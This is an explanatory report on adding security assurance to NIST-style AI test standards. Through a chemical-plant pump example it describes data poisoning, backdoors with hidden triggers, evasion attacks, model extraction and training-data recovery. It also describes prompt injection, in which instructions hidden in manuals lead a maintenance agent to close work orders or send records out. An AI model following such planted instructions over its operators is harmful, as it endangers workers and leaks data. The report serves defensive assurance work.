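# Security assurance requirements for AI systems beside safety assurance in federal test standards

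## What is security assurance for an AI system, and where do federal standards stand?

Security assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system withstands deliberate attack up to a stated level. Safety assurance is the same kind of confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in its intended use. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so someone who can tamper with the data can change the behaviour without touching the code.

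In the United States, most of the work on how to test AI systems falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards and guidelines. NIST has issued separate drafts on testing AI and on securing it. No federal agency appears to have published an AI test standard with both a safety assurance section and a security assurance section. The closest is a July 2025 outline for a general standard on AI testing. Anyone who wants to know what a security section would contain has to piece it together from several documents and infer some of the connections between them.

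### An example: predicting when a pump will fail

A chemical plant might use predictive maintenance for its several hundred pumps. Sensors on each pump record vibration, temperature and pressure. A model trained on past readings and repair records estimates the chance that a pump will break down within the next week. When the estimate passes a threshold, the maintenance software opens a work order and a technician inspects the pump.

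The model may miss a failure because the plant bought a new type of pump whose bearings wear in a way that never appeared in the training data, or because a sensor drifted. If a seal then bursts, hot liquid can escape and injure someone nearby. Preventing such unintended harm is a matter of safety.

An attacker can cause the same burst seal. A contractor with access to the repair records could relabel the readings that came before past breakdowns as normal, so that the next version of the model learns to ignore the warning signs. This is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The contractor could instead alter the live readings on their way from the sensor. Altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output is called evasion.

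An attack can harm an AI system's owner without injuring anyone. For example, a competitor could copy the model while every pump keeps running perfectly. An attacker could also flood the plant with false alarms, which would reduce production and, after a few weeks, might lead technicians to ignore real alarms. Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and software unaltered) and availability (keeping the service running). Safety and security overlap where a loss of integrity or availability leads to an injury, but much of security lies outside that overlap.

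The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs them. It is a small part of the AI solution, which is the whole deployed system: model, data, software, infrastructure, tools and the people who operate it. At the plant, the solution includes the sensors, the network, the database of repair records, the process that retrains the model every few months, the work-order software and the technician. The contractor who does the poisoning never touches the model itself, only other parts of the solution.

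### The parts of an assurance requirement

A requirement is a statement of what must be true of a system, precise enough for an assessor to decide whether the system meets it. "The system shall be secure" fails as a requirement because no assessor could say what result would count against it. Evidence is any record that helps an assessor decide whether a system meets a requirement, such as test results, access logs or design documents.

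A usable assurance requirement has five parts: a claim, a scope, a test, the evidence the test produces, and an acceptance criterion. The table gives one safety requirement and one security requirement for the pump system. The wording and figures are illustrative and do not come from any published standard.

| Part | Safety requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system warns of a breakdown early enough for a repair. | The system still warns in time after someone has tampered with the repair records. |
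| Scope | All pump types at the plant, in normal operation, from sensor to work order. | The same, plus the record database and the retraining process. The attacker is a contractor who can edit 1% of the records and knows how the model learns. |
| Test | Assessors replay a year of readings that the model has never seen and that include known breakdowns. | Assessors alter 1% of the records in the most damaging ways they can devise, retrain the model and replay the same year. |
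| Evidence | A log of warnings set against breakdown dates, with the versions of the data and model. | The same log before and after tampering, with a record of every alteration the assessors tried. |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 95% of breakdowns draw a warning 48 hours ahead. | The warning rate falls by no more than two percentage points under the worst alteration found. |

Most of the extra work in the right-hand column goes into defining the scope, which has to describe a possible attacker. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Without a threat model, the requirement would cover attackers of unlimited ability. A contractor who could rewrite every repair record, for example, would defeat almost any model trained on those records, so a plant could not realistically promise to withstand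 him. The definition of security assurance allows for this limit with the words "up to a stated level".

The security acceptance criterion is also less repeatable than the safety one, because "the worst alteration found" depends on who looked and for how long. A second team might find something worse, whereas replaying the same year of readings through the same model would give much the same warning rate.

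### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST uses the term TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, to cover the ways of assessing an AI system. NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a future TEVV standard, distinguishes between these four terms, which people who work on AI often use loosely.

Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a clear and documented method to determine, in numbers or otherwise, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Comparing several software vendors is one example. Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation, and NIST took their definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Verification establishes whether a product meets the specifications its developers were building to. Validation establishes whether it meets the requirements of a particular use, so whoever does it has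 to know the user and the setting. Testing is one of many methods of evaluation, and NIST defines it narrowly as a strictly specified determination of measurable characteristics that follows a repeatable procedure.

At the plant, the vendor verifies the model by showing that it detects bearing wear at the rate the contract specifies. The plant validates the system by checking whether its own technicians, working with its own pumps, get warnings they can act on. A product can pass verification and still fail validation, and the same is true of its security. For example, a vendor could verify that the database rejects changes from anyone without a password, as specified, but the system would still fail validation at a plant where every contractor has a password.

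Much security work takes the form of red teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for a way into the system. A red team that improvises is evaluating the system, but it is hardly testing it under NIST's narrow definition, because nobody could repeat the procedure exactly. NIST notes in its outline that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with the term's use in other fields, and it wants to avoid such inconsistencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber agency, treats AI red teaming as a subset of TEVV, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). That is consistent with NIST's definition if red teaming counts as evaluation. A security section that accepted only tests in the strict sense would then exclude the method that most resembles a real attack.

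### Where security sits in the outline

The planned standard has five clauses, which cover scope, references, terminology, concepts, and the governance and processes that an organisation needs. Two appendices would hold worked examples and a catalogue of methods. The fifth clause includes security among the typical concerns that an organisation may have to turn into requirements. NIST also lists functional safety (for example, preventing injuries), prevention of abuse or misuse, privacy, quality, and performance and efficiency.

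NIST treats security and safety as separate concerns, which supports the idea of pairing them, but its document gives neither a section of its own. This is because NIST wants a high-level framework that helps people design their own assessments, and it considers the field to be changing too fast for a standard to prescribe particular methods.

NIST describes misuse, which is easily grouped with security, as using a system outside its intended purpose to cause harm deliberately. An employee who read the pump predictions to pick the weakest pump to sabotage would be misusing a system that worked as designed, while the contractor who edits the repair records is attacking the system itself. Access controls might stop both of them, but a test of whether the model resists poisoned data would not measure protection against the employee's misuse.

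In the outline's most useful example for security, NIST says that if an organisation takes "system security" to mean the security of the model alone, its findings "would not actually reflect system security", because they leave out areas such as infrastructure. At the plant, assessors could test the model on thousands of distorted readings, find its output stable, and still miss that forty people share the password to the repair database.

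NIST is frank about what TEVV cannot do, and several of the limits bear directly on security:

- Training data may be too extensive to review, or partly unavailable. An assessor who suspects poisoning may therefore have no way to check the records one by one.
- Evaluators of ordinary software often take a system apart, evaluate the pieces and then evaluate how they fit together. AI models behave too unpredictably inside a larger system for this to work well.
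- The developer understands the model but may not know how customers use it. The customer knows the use and lacks the technical insight.
- Results age, because the surroundings of a system change and some systems keep learning after deployment.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and many findings will therefore be probabilities. NIST also accepts that evaluators cannot assess some characteristics as rigorously as high-assurance work demands. It mainly recommends that they record what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made the choices they did. A security section could adopt that advice almost unchanged for the evidence part of each requirement.

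NIST's older risk management framework for AI, *AI RMF 1.0*, gives a reason to keep the two sections coordinated after they are written. In it, NIST describes the characteristics that make a system trustworthy and cautions that addressing them individually will not ensure a trustworthy system, since tradeoffs usually arise. The plant would soon face such a tradeoff. Locking the repair database against all late edits protects the training data, but it also stops an honest engineer from correcting a wrong entry that is teaching the model to miss failures.

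### From NIST to an international committee

NIST released the outline on 29 July 2025 and took comments until 12 September for the first full draft (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*, 2025). The outline is part of NIST's Zero Drafts pilot project, announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then gives away. NIST set up the project because people kept raising two competing demands, that AI standards come quickly and that they involve a wider range of experts than standards committees usually attract.

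Under the plan, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI chooses to propose the draft as a new project, it goes to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that handles AI standards that apply across industries. If SC 42 takes up the proposal, its members decide the final text by consensus. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that point, or to have more influence over the result than a typical contributor to a national delegation.

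"Federal test standard" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the final document would be a voluntary international standard developed from a federal first draft. A US agency that wanted it to include a security assurance section would have to persuade the committee or put the section in a document of its own.

On 30 July 2026, a year and a day after the TEVV outline came out, NIST still listed only that outline and no full draft. The pilot's other document, on how developers should describe their models and datasets to the public, had reached a first public draft that same month. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, says in the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency is working to draft concrete text from its outlines and the comments on them.

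A week later, NIST published a fuller document on TEVV as part of a different line of work. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, came out as a draft on 7 August with comments open until 6 October. It gives organisations a method for building assessments around their own objectives. The assessment puts an AI system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, NIST's term for units tied to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, welcomes the absence of a fixed list of tests and points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's Law, the observation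 that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Because the framework is so flexible, however, an organisation that doesn't name attack among its objectives in the first stage could complete all four and learn nothing about how the system withstands attack.

### Why federal documents now say "super intelligence"

Readers who look up these documents will find that the term for AI changes after 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires executive agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the order's number as EO 14434. Statutes keep the old term, as do regulations,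 contracts and other documents that agencies issued before the order.

SI is a new name for the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the order's text as reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The pump model meets this definition. The new name is confusing because outside the government "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

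The definition of AI may change, and that could alter which systems a federal standard covers. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the president's science and technology assistant had 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence (SI) for Congress to enact, and to assess whether it should modify or replace the definition of AI. Mondaq raises the more immediate concern that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards. The TEVV draft would face this problem, since NIST would have to write about SI and then give the text to a committee whose standards use "AI", which remains the clearer term and covers the same systems.

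### Security drafts outside the test standard

While the TEVV outline was pending, NIST published a good deal on AI security in other documents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to organisations that adopt AI, according to the National Law Review. A 2026 draft, SP 800-239, covers the data centres where AI models are trained and run. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and security gaps with basic recommendations.

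Another project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its title included "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the order. One of its five proposed use cases is "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI". The pump model fits this broad category, although NIST's list does not mention maintenance.

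The testing drafts have developed separately. They include the TEVV outline, TEVV-Athlon and NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that a computer can score) for language models. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports NIST's view that such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a fixed benchmark represents them poorly.

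The division between the security drafts and the testing drafts leaves a gap, though it is understandable because evaluating a model and defending a network have traditionally been different jobs. The security drafts deal mainly with threats and with what developers and operators should put in place, while the testing drafts deal mainly with how to assess a system against the objectives its owner has chosen. A security assurance section would connect the two by specifying attacks, tests that mount those attacks, and results that count as failure.

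The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model has to include much the same items. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 with a glossary of security terms, and intends it to inform other standards on assessing the security of AI systems. The new edition concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which can take actions as well as give answers, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

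## What can an attacker do to the model and its data?

An attacker can interfere with an AI system at almost any stage, from the collection of training data through years of use. What they can do depends mainly on their access. Someone who can edit the training records can cause the model to learn something false, while someone who can only send it questions may still be able to copy it or slow it down.

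The main federal reference on these attacks is NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The current final edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. Its successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, is a November 2026 draft that was not final in early December. A standard that must cite a final text would have to use the 2025 edition for now.

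### How NIST classifies attacks

In the 2025 edition, Hamin and five co-authors cover predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates quantities, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They sort attacks on both by the same four features as the new draft: stage, goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers' goals largely match those in ordinary security, which are to breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and the term covers both leaks of personal data and theft of details about a model. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, for example when a user writes prompts that get around a chatbot developer's safeguards.

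NIST lists six capabilities that matter in attacks on predictive AI. At the pump plant they would look like this:

- **Training data control:** the contractor can add or change repair records.
- **Label limit:** an attacker can supply readings, but someone else decides whether those readings came before a breakdown. This item is really a restriction on the attacker.
- **Model control:** an attacker can change the weights themselves.
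- **Source code control:** an attacker can change the training software or a library that it uses.
- **Testing data control:** an attacker can alter the live readings. "Testing data" here means whatever the model sees after training.
- **Query access:** an attacker can send readings to the model and see its estimates.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as everyone else. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the system performs in the worst case.

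The NIST report by Hamin and co-authors gives each class of attack a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning. A security requirement could include the code to identify exactly which attack it covers. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report has noted an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking for corrections before copying the codes.

NIST's taxonomy would not be enough on its own for a security section. It leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run a model, because other taxonomies already cover them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the broader criticism that NIST's taxonomy and the best-known industry lists each cover only part of the threats. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism is fair for anyone who has to secure a whole AI solution.

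The *SAFE-AI* framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) can help find gaps in a list of threats. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for federal agencies. It divides a system into its environment (such as networks and storage), its platform (the operating system and application software), its model and its data, and requires every risk to be addressed in at least one of the four. A threat list with nothing under "environment" is probably incomplete.

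### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens before the model is finished. The attacker needs to control some of the training data, often only a small part. They might be an employee with a database password or a stranger who posts text online that a developer later collects. According to Hamin and co-authors, even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

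Some poisoning attacks try to make the whole model useless, which is a loss of availability. In 2008, researchers showed how to do this to a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary email. Once the filter had learned from these messages, it began to reject legitimate mail too, which leads people to turn a filter off. Such attacks are fairly easy to notice because the model's accuracy drops sharply.

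One attack in the taxonomy closely resembles the pump example. Some industrial plants use AI to detect cyberattacks on their control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant, because the signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while the operators are collecting training data. This can teach the detector to accept such signals, so that it misses the real attack later. The attacker doesn't need access to the training database, because the plant's routine data collection adds the false readings to it.

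Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for only a few chosen cases and damages integrity. An attacker who controls the labels can simply add mislabeled examples for the model to learn from. A clean-label attack is harder because the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. This is a realistic position for a malware author, because anyone can submit a file to the services that collect samples for antivirus companies, but the services decide how to label it.

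An attacker can also target a group of similar cases. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples required grows with the size of the group, so a small group takes only a few. Suppose three of the plant's 300 pumps carry the most dangerous liquid and break down as often as the others. If the contractor poisons only the records for those three, the model could miss all their failures while its overall warning rate falls by about one percentage point. The illustrative security requirement in the previous section allowed a fall of two points, so the system would pass. A better requirement would also set a limit for each group of pumps whose failure could injure someone.

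Targeted attacks are hard to defend against, and researchers have proved limits to what any defence can do against attacks aimed at a group. This is one reason a security section would have to cover who can write to the training data as well as how the finished model performs.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, whatever else the image showed.

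For most backdoors, the attacker has to place a trigger in the training data and then present it again once the model is in use. Hamin and co-authors know of no other class of attack that requires control at both stages. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, which is a particular concern when a company pays someone else to train its model.

The trigger can be hard to spot. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, and unnoticeable sounds for speech-processing systems. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on new data. At the plant, the trigger might be a faint vibration at one frequency. The contractor could add that vibration to readings from failing pumps and label them as normal. Months later, an accomplice who reproduced the vibration on a real pump could suppress warnings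 about that pump.

Backdoors are hard for an assessor to find because a model learns them the same way it learns everything else, by associating a pattern with an answer. One group of researchers showed that without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Most existing detection methods also assume an image classifier and a trigger that never changes, so they may not suit vibration data.

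How much poisoned data an attacker needs matters for a standard. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), on text that included poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not work reliably.

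The experiment suggests that a fixed number of documents may be enough for an attack. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they learn from more text. If a fixed number is enough, a threat model for a language model should state how many documents the attacker can insert, rather than a percentage like the 1% in the pump example. A percentage may still suit a small model that learns from one plant's records.

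The experiment does not show that 250 documents would work on the much larger models that companies now sell, or that they could implant something more harmful than gibberish, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering.

### Compromised models, datasets and libraries

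Most organisations build an AI system by downloading a pre-trained model, fine-tuning it on their own data and running it with third-party software. An attacker who compromises the pre-trained model or the software can reach every customer who uses it without breaking into their networks.

The attacker must have access to a supplier or become one. They could poison a public dataset, alter a model's weights before publishing it, or hide malicious code in a library. Some researchers have built backdoors into a model's structure. The damage depends on what the attacker inserts. A backdoored model harms integrity, while malicious code can do almost anything the computer running it is allowed to do.

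Federated learning creates a similar risk. Several organisations train one model together by sending updates to a central server, so none of them has to share its raw data. A pump manufacturer might train its model this way across fifty customers' plants. An attacker who controlled one plant could send harmful updates that affect the other forty-nine.

Kressel and colleagues argue that most organisations will acquire large language models from outside because training them is so expensive, and that these buyers have "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them. Vendors describe their huge training datasets poorly, and a buyer can learn little from the weights. The plant's engineers cannot inspect a downloaded model the way they could inspect a replacement valve before installing it.

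Recent measurements suggest that attackers have started to hide instructions, as well as code, in software components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study in which the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Some came from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Others were MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools and data, or agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular task.

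Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions planted in an agent's tools), and only 16% ran code when installed or imported. For agent skills the figures were 26% and 0%, so a scanner that looks only for code that runs on installation would have found nothing in the skills. In 44% of the skills, instructions told an agent to send data out.

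These percentages describe components that Ox had already flagged, so they do not show what share of all MCP servers or skills is malicious. Ox also sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. The most useful finding for a standard seems to be that 82% of the flagged MCP servers were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. A common way to catch tampering is to compare a component with an earlier, clean copy, but those servers had none.

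### Theft of the weights

An attacker can steal a trained model by gaining access to the place where the developer stores or runs its weights, perhaps through a stolen password, a software flaw or a dishonest employee. NIST's taxonomy does not treat this as a separate class of attack because it is a conventional break-in with an unusual target. A standard that took its threats only from that taxonomy could therefore leave out the theft of weights, which are among the most valuable things a developer has to protect.

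Model theft is a loss of confidentiality, and the victim may not notice at first because the original model still works. The direct harm is commercial, since a competitor gets for free a model that may have cost a great deal to train. The thief can also run a stolen generative model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

The theft makes other attacks easier too. A black-box attacker who has the weights is close to a white-box attacker. They can work out privately how to fool the model, then try the result once on the real system. A plant's limit on queries per user would not help, because the attacker no longer needs queries to develop the attack. A threat model that assumes black-box attackers therefore depends on the weights staying secret.

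### Evasion

Evasion attacks happen after training and compromise the model's integrity. The attacker needs to control some of the model's input, and may alter it so slightly that a person would not notice, for example by making tiny changes to many pixels in an image.

A white-box attacker can find such a change by solving an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* to the original input *x* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, where *f* is the model and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. The weights make this much easier because the attacker can use them to calculate how a slight change to each number in the input would affect the output. The attacker adjusts the input in the direction that best moves the output towards *t*, and repeats this until the answer changes.

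An attacker without the weights can do something similar by trial and error. They send slightly different inputs, watch how the answers change and estimate the best way to alter the input. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Hamin and co-authors. The attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try the same attack on the real model. This often succeeds because models trained for the same job tend to make similar mistakes.

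Laboratory attacks do not always carry over to physical systems. An attacker can change any pixel in a digital image, but altered sensor readings have to stay believable. If a pump's vibration reading fell to zero while its motor continued to draw power, a technician or a simple software check might notice. Researchers who attacked network traffic classifiers had the same problem, because methods designed for images produced traffic that could not exist. Some attacks do work in the physical world, however. Researchers have misled road sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition systems with printed glasses frames.

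Criminals mostly use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, made deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. The figure does not show how many succeeded. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to pass the checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

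A study of a commercial detector for phishing websites examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, and found 100 in which someone had altered the page to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. A security section should therefore call for tests with simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones, since a model that resists calculated attacks could still fail when someone puts tape over a sensor.

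### Prompt injection and attacks on agents

The pump model takes numbers as input, so nobody can give it instructions. But a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in that material so that the model follows them instead of the operator's.

In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions and needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker may try to get past the model's safeguards or make it reveal its operator's confidential instructions. In one attack, a chatbot refused a question containing a forbidden word but answered it when researchers drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

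Indirect injection requires even less access to the system. The attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or the output of a tool and waits for the model to read them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) gives the examples of instructions to forward a file and to send a payment. The victim is usually an honest user who asked for something routine, such as a summary of the day's messages.

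Suppose the plant adds a maintenance assistant based on a language model. It reads technicians' notes and suppliers' manuals and can open and close work orders. Without an account at the plant or access to its network, someone at a supplier could hide an instruction in a manual to close every open order for a certain pump. The pump would then go unrepaired even if the model that predicts breakdowns worked perfectly.

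Prompt injection can harm all three security properties. It harms integrity when the assistant closes the wrong order, confidentiality when it sends repair records to an outsider, and availability when the hidden text stops it from doing its job. The amount of harm depends on the assistant's permissions. If it could only summarise manuals, the attacker could produce a misleading summary but not cancel a repair.

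This is why AI agents have become the main concern. In January 2026, NIST asked industry for information on how to secure them. According to the request (Federal Register, 2026), staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had demonstrated agent hijacking. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that NIST also named backdoors and data poisoning as risks and noted that some agents may run with little or no human oversight.

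The 2025 taxonomy covered agent security in a section of less than a page. NIST's draft successor adds an index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one, according to the NIST bulletin that announced it. Because each attack has a code, a security section could set requirements for agents as precisely as for other systems. The codes could still change before NIST finalizes the draft.

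Such an index might need to cover risks like those listed by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP's ten core risks for agents include misuse of tools, impersonation of another agent, manipulation of an agent's memory, and failures that spread between agents. An agent with a memory could, for instance, store a malicious instruction one day and act on it weeks later. Some of the ten risks can arise without an attacker. A failure that spreads between agents might begin with an ordinary mistake, in which case the safety section would have to cover it too.

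### Copying a model through its query interface

An attacker who cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to copy much of its behavior using only query access. This is called model extraction. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. The copy can give similar answers even if its internals differ from the original's. Attackers can also use queries to learn specific facts about the model, such as its structure.

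Extraction is a loss of confidentiality. It does similar harm to stealing the file of weights, although the copy is usually less exact. Extraction is also harder than theft to distinguish from normal use, because each query could have come from a paying customer.

An attacker can use a copied model to prepare a different attack. Hamin and co-authors describe how researchers got past email protection from the security company Proofpoint. They trained their own imitation of its model, studied what fooled it and used those findings against the real system. This was a demonstration and led to no criminal use. It suggests that a security section should treat extraction as more than a commercial matter, because an attacker could use a copy of a safety model to find dangerous readings that the original fails to notice.

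### Recovering training data

An attacker can also extract information about the data a model was trained on. Again, query access is often enough, and the loss is one of confidentiality. The attack may harm people who have never used the system and do not know that it was trained on their records.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers the content of training records. In membership inference, the attacker determines only whether a particular record was in the training data. This works because many models respond a little differently, often with more confidence, to examples from their training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, proof that someone's record was in the data is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

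In property inference, an attacker learns facts about the dataset as a whole. A competitor of the chemical plant might want to know what share of the plant's pumps failed last year, even if it doesn't care about any single repair record. With language models, an attacker may be able to extract passages of the training text or information other users have typed in.

Encryption during training stops outsiders from reading the data while the developer builds the model, but the finished model can still reveal what it learned. Kressel and colleagues write that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model and protect the model accordingly. An agency that fine-tuned a model on tax records, for example, would have to guard the weights as carefully as the records.

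### Exhausting the service

In the last group of attacks, the attacker tries to make the system too slow or too expensive to use. Attackers can flood an AI service with requests, as they can any other online service. They can also send inputs that force the model to do an unusual amount of computation, so that far fewer requests have the same effect. NIST calls this an energy-latency attack. It requires only black-box query access, and researchers have demonstrated it on image and language models.

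The system becomes less available, and its owner may face a large computing bill. An hour's delay would be an annoyance in most office software, but in the pump system it could mean that a warning arrives after the seal has burst, which is a safety failure even though the model's prediction was correct.

### The threats to the pump system

The table gives illustrative examples of these threats to the pump system. The row on prompt injection assumes that the plant has installed the maintenance assistant described above.

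| Threat | Entry point | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Repair records that a contractor can edit, or false sensor readings that enter the next round of training | The model learns to ignore warning signs, perhaps only for the most dangerous pumps. |
| Backdoor | Training records, then the vibration signal of a working pump | Warnings stop whenever an attacker produces the trigger. |
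| Compromised supplier | A downloaded model, dataset or software library | The system contains a backdoor or malicious code from its first day. |
| Theft of weights | The server or cloud account that stores the model | A competitor gets the model, and an attacker can look for its blind spots in private. |
| Evasion | A sensor, or the network between the sensor and the model | A failing pump looks healthy, or a healthy one triggers a needless shutdown. |
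| Prompt injection | A technician's note or supplier's manual that the assistant reads | The assistant closes a work order or sends repair records to an outsider. |
| Model extraction | The interface through which customers request predictions | A competitor builds a similar model, or an attacker practises on the copy. |
| Recovery of training data | The same interface, or a stolen copy of the model | Outsiders learn how often the plant's pumps fail, or details from individual repair records. |
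| Exhaustion of the service | The same interface, or the network that carries the readings | Warnings arrive too late for a repair. |

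## Why does passing a safety test not show that a system is secure?

Many of the attacks in the table above would not show up in an ordinary safety test, because nobody in such a test presents a backdoor's trigger or tampers with a sensor. A safety test estimates how often a system fails under the conditions its users expect. In a security test, someone looks for a way to make the system fail, and the result depends on whether they find one.

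Safety testers estimate the probability that a system fails on an input drawn at random from those it meets in normal use. Security testers want to know whether an attacker with a given level of knowledge and access can produce any input that makes it fail, however rare that input would be in normal use. Suppose one combination of vibration readings in a trillion makes the pump model miss a breakdown. The plant will probably never meet that combination by accident, but an attacker who works it out can use it whenever they like.

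### What 3,000 trials without an error can prove

Suppose assessors give the plant's maintenance assistant 3,000 ordinary documents to read, and it never closes a work order that should stay open. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* per document and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, the assessors can rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after *n* trials without an error is roughly 3/*n*.

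An error rate of 0.1% might be good enough for safety. At that rate, a plant that receives 20 documents a week would see about one wrong closure a year, and a technician might well notice it.

But an attacker might be able to send 1,000 documents in an afternoon. Assume for now that each one has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It would be about 10% with 100 attempts and 95% with 3,000.

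To keep an attacker with 1,000 attempts below a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005% or less. Assessors would need about 58,000 trials without an error to show this with 95% confidence, and far more for an attacker with a million attempts.

The 0.1% figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower. That bound holds only if the trials are independent, the documents resemble those in real use, and the assessors recognise every error. The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success and that nobody blocks the sender, though the plant could limit how many documents it accepts from one supplier.

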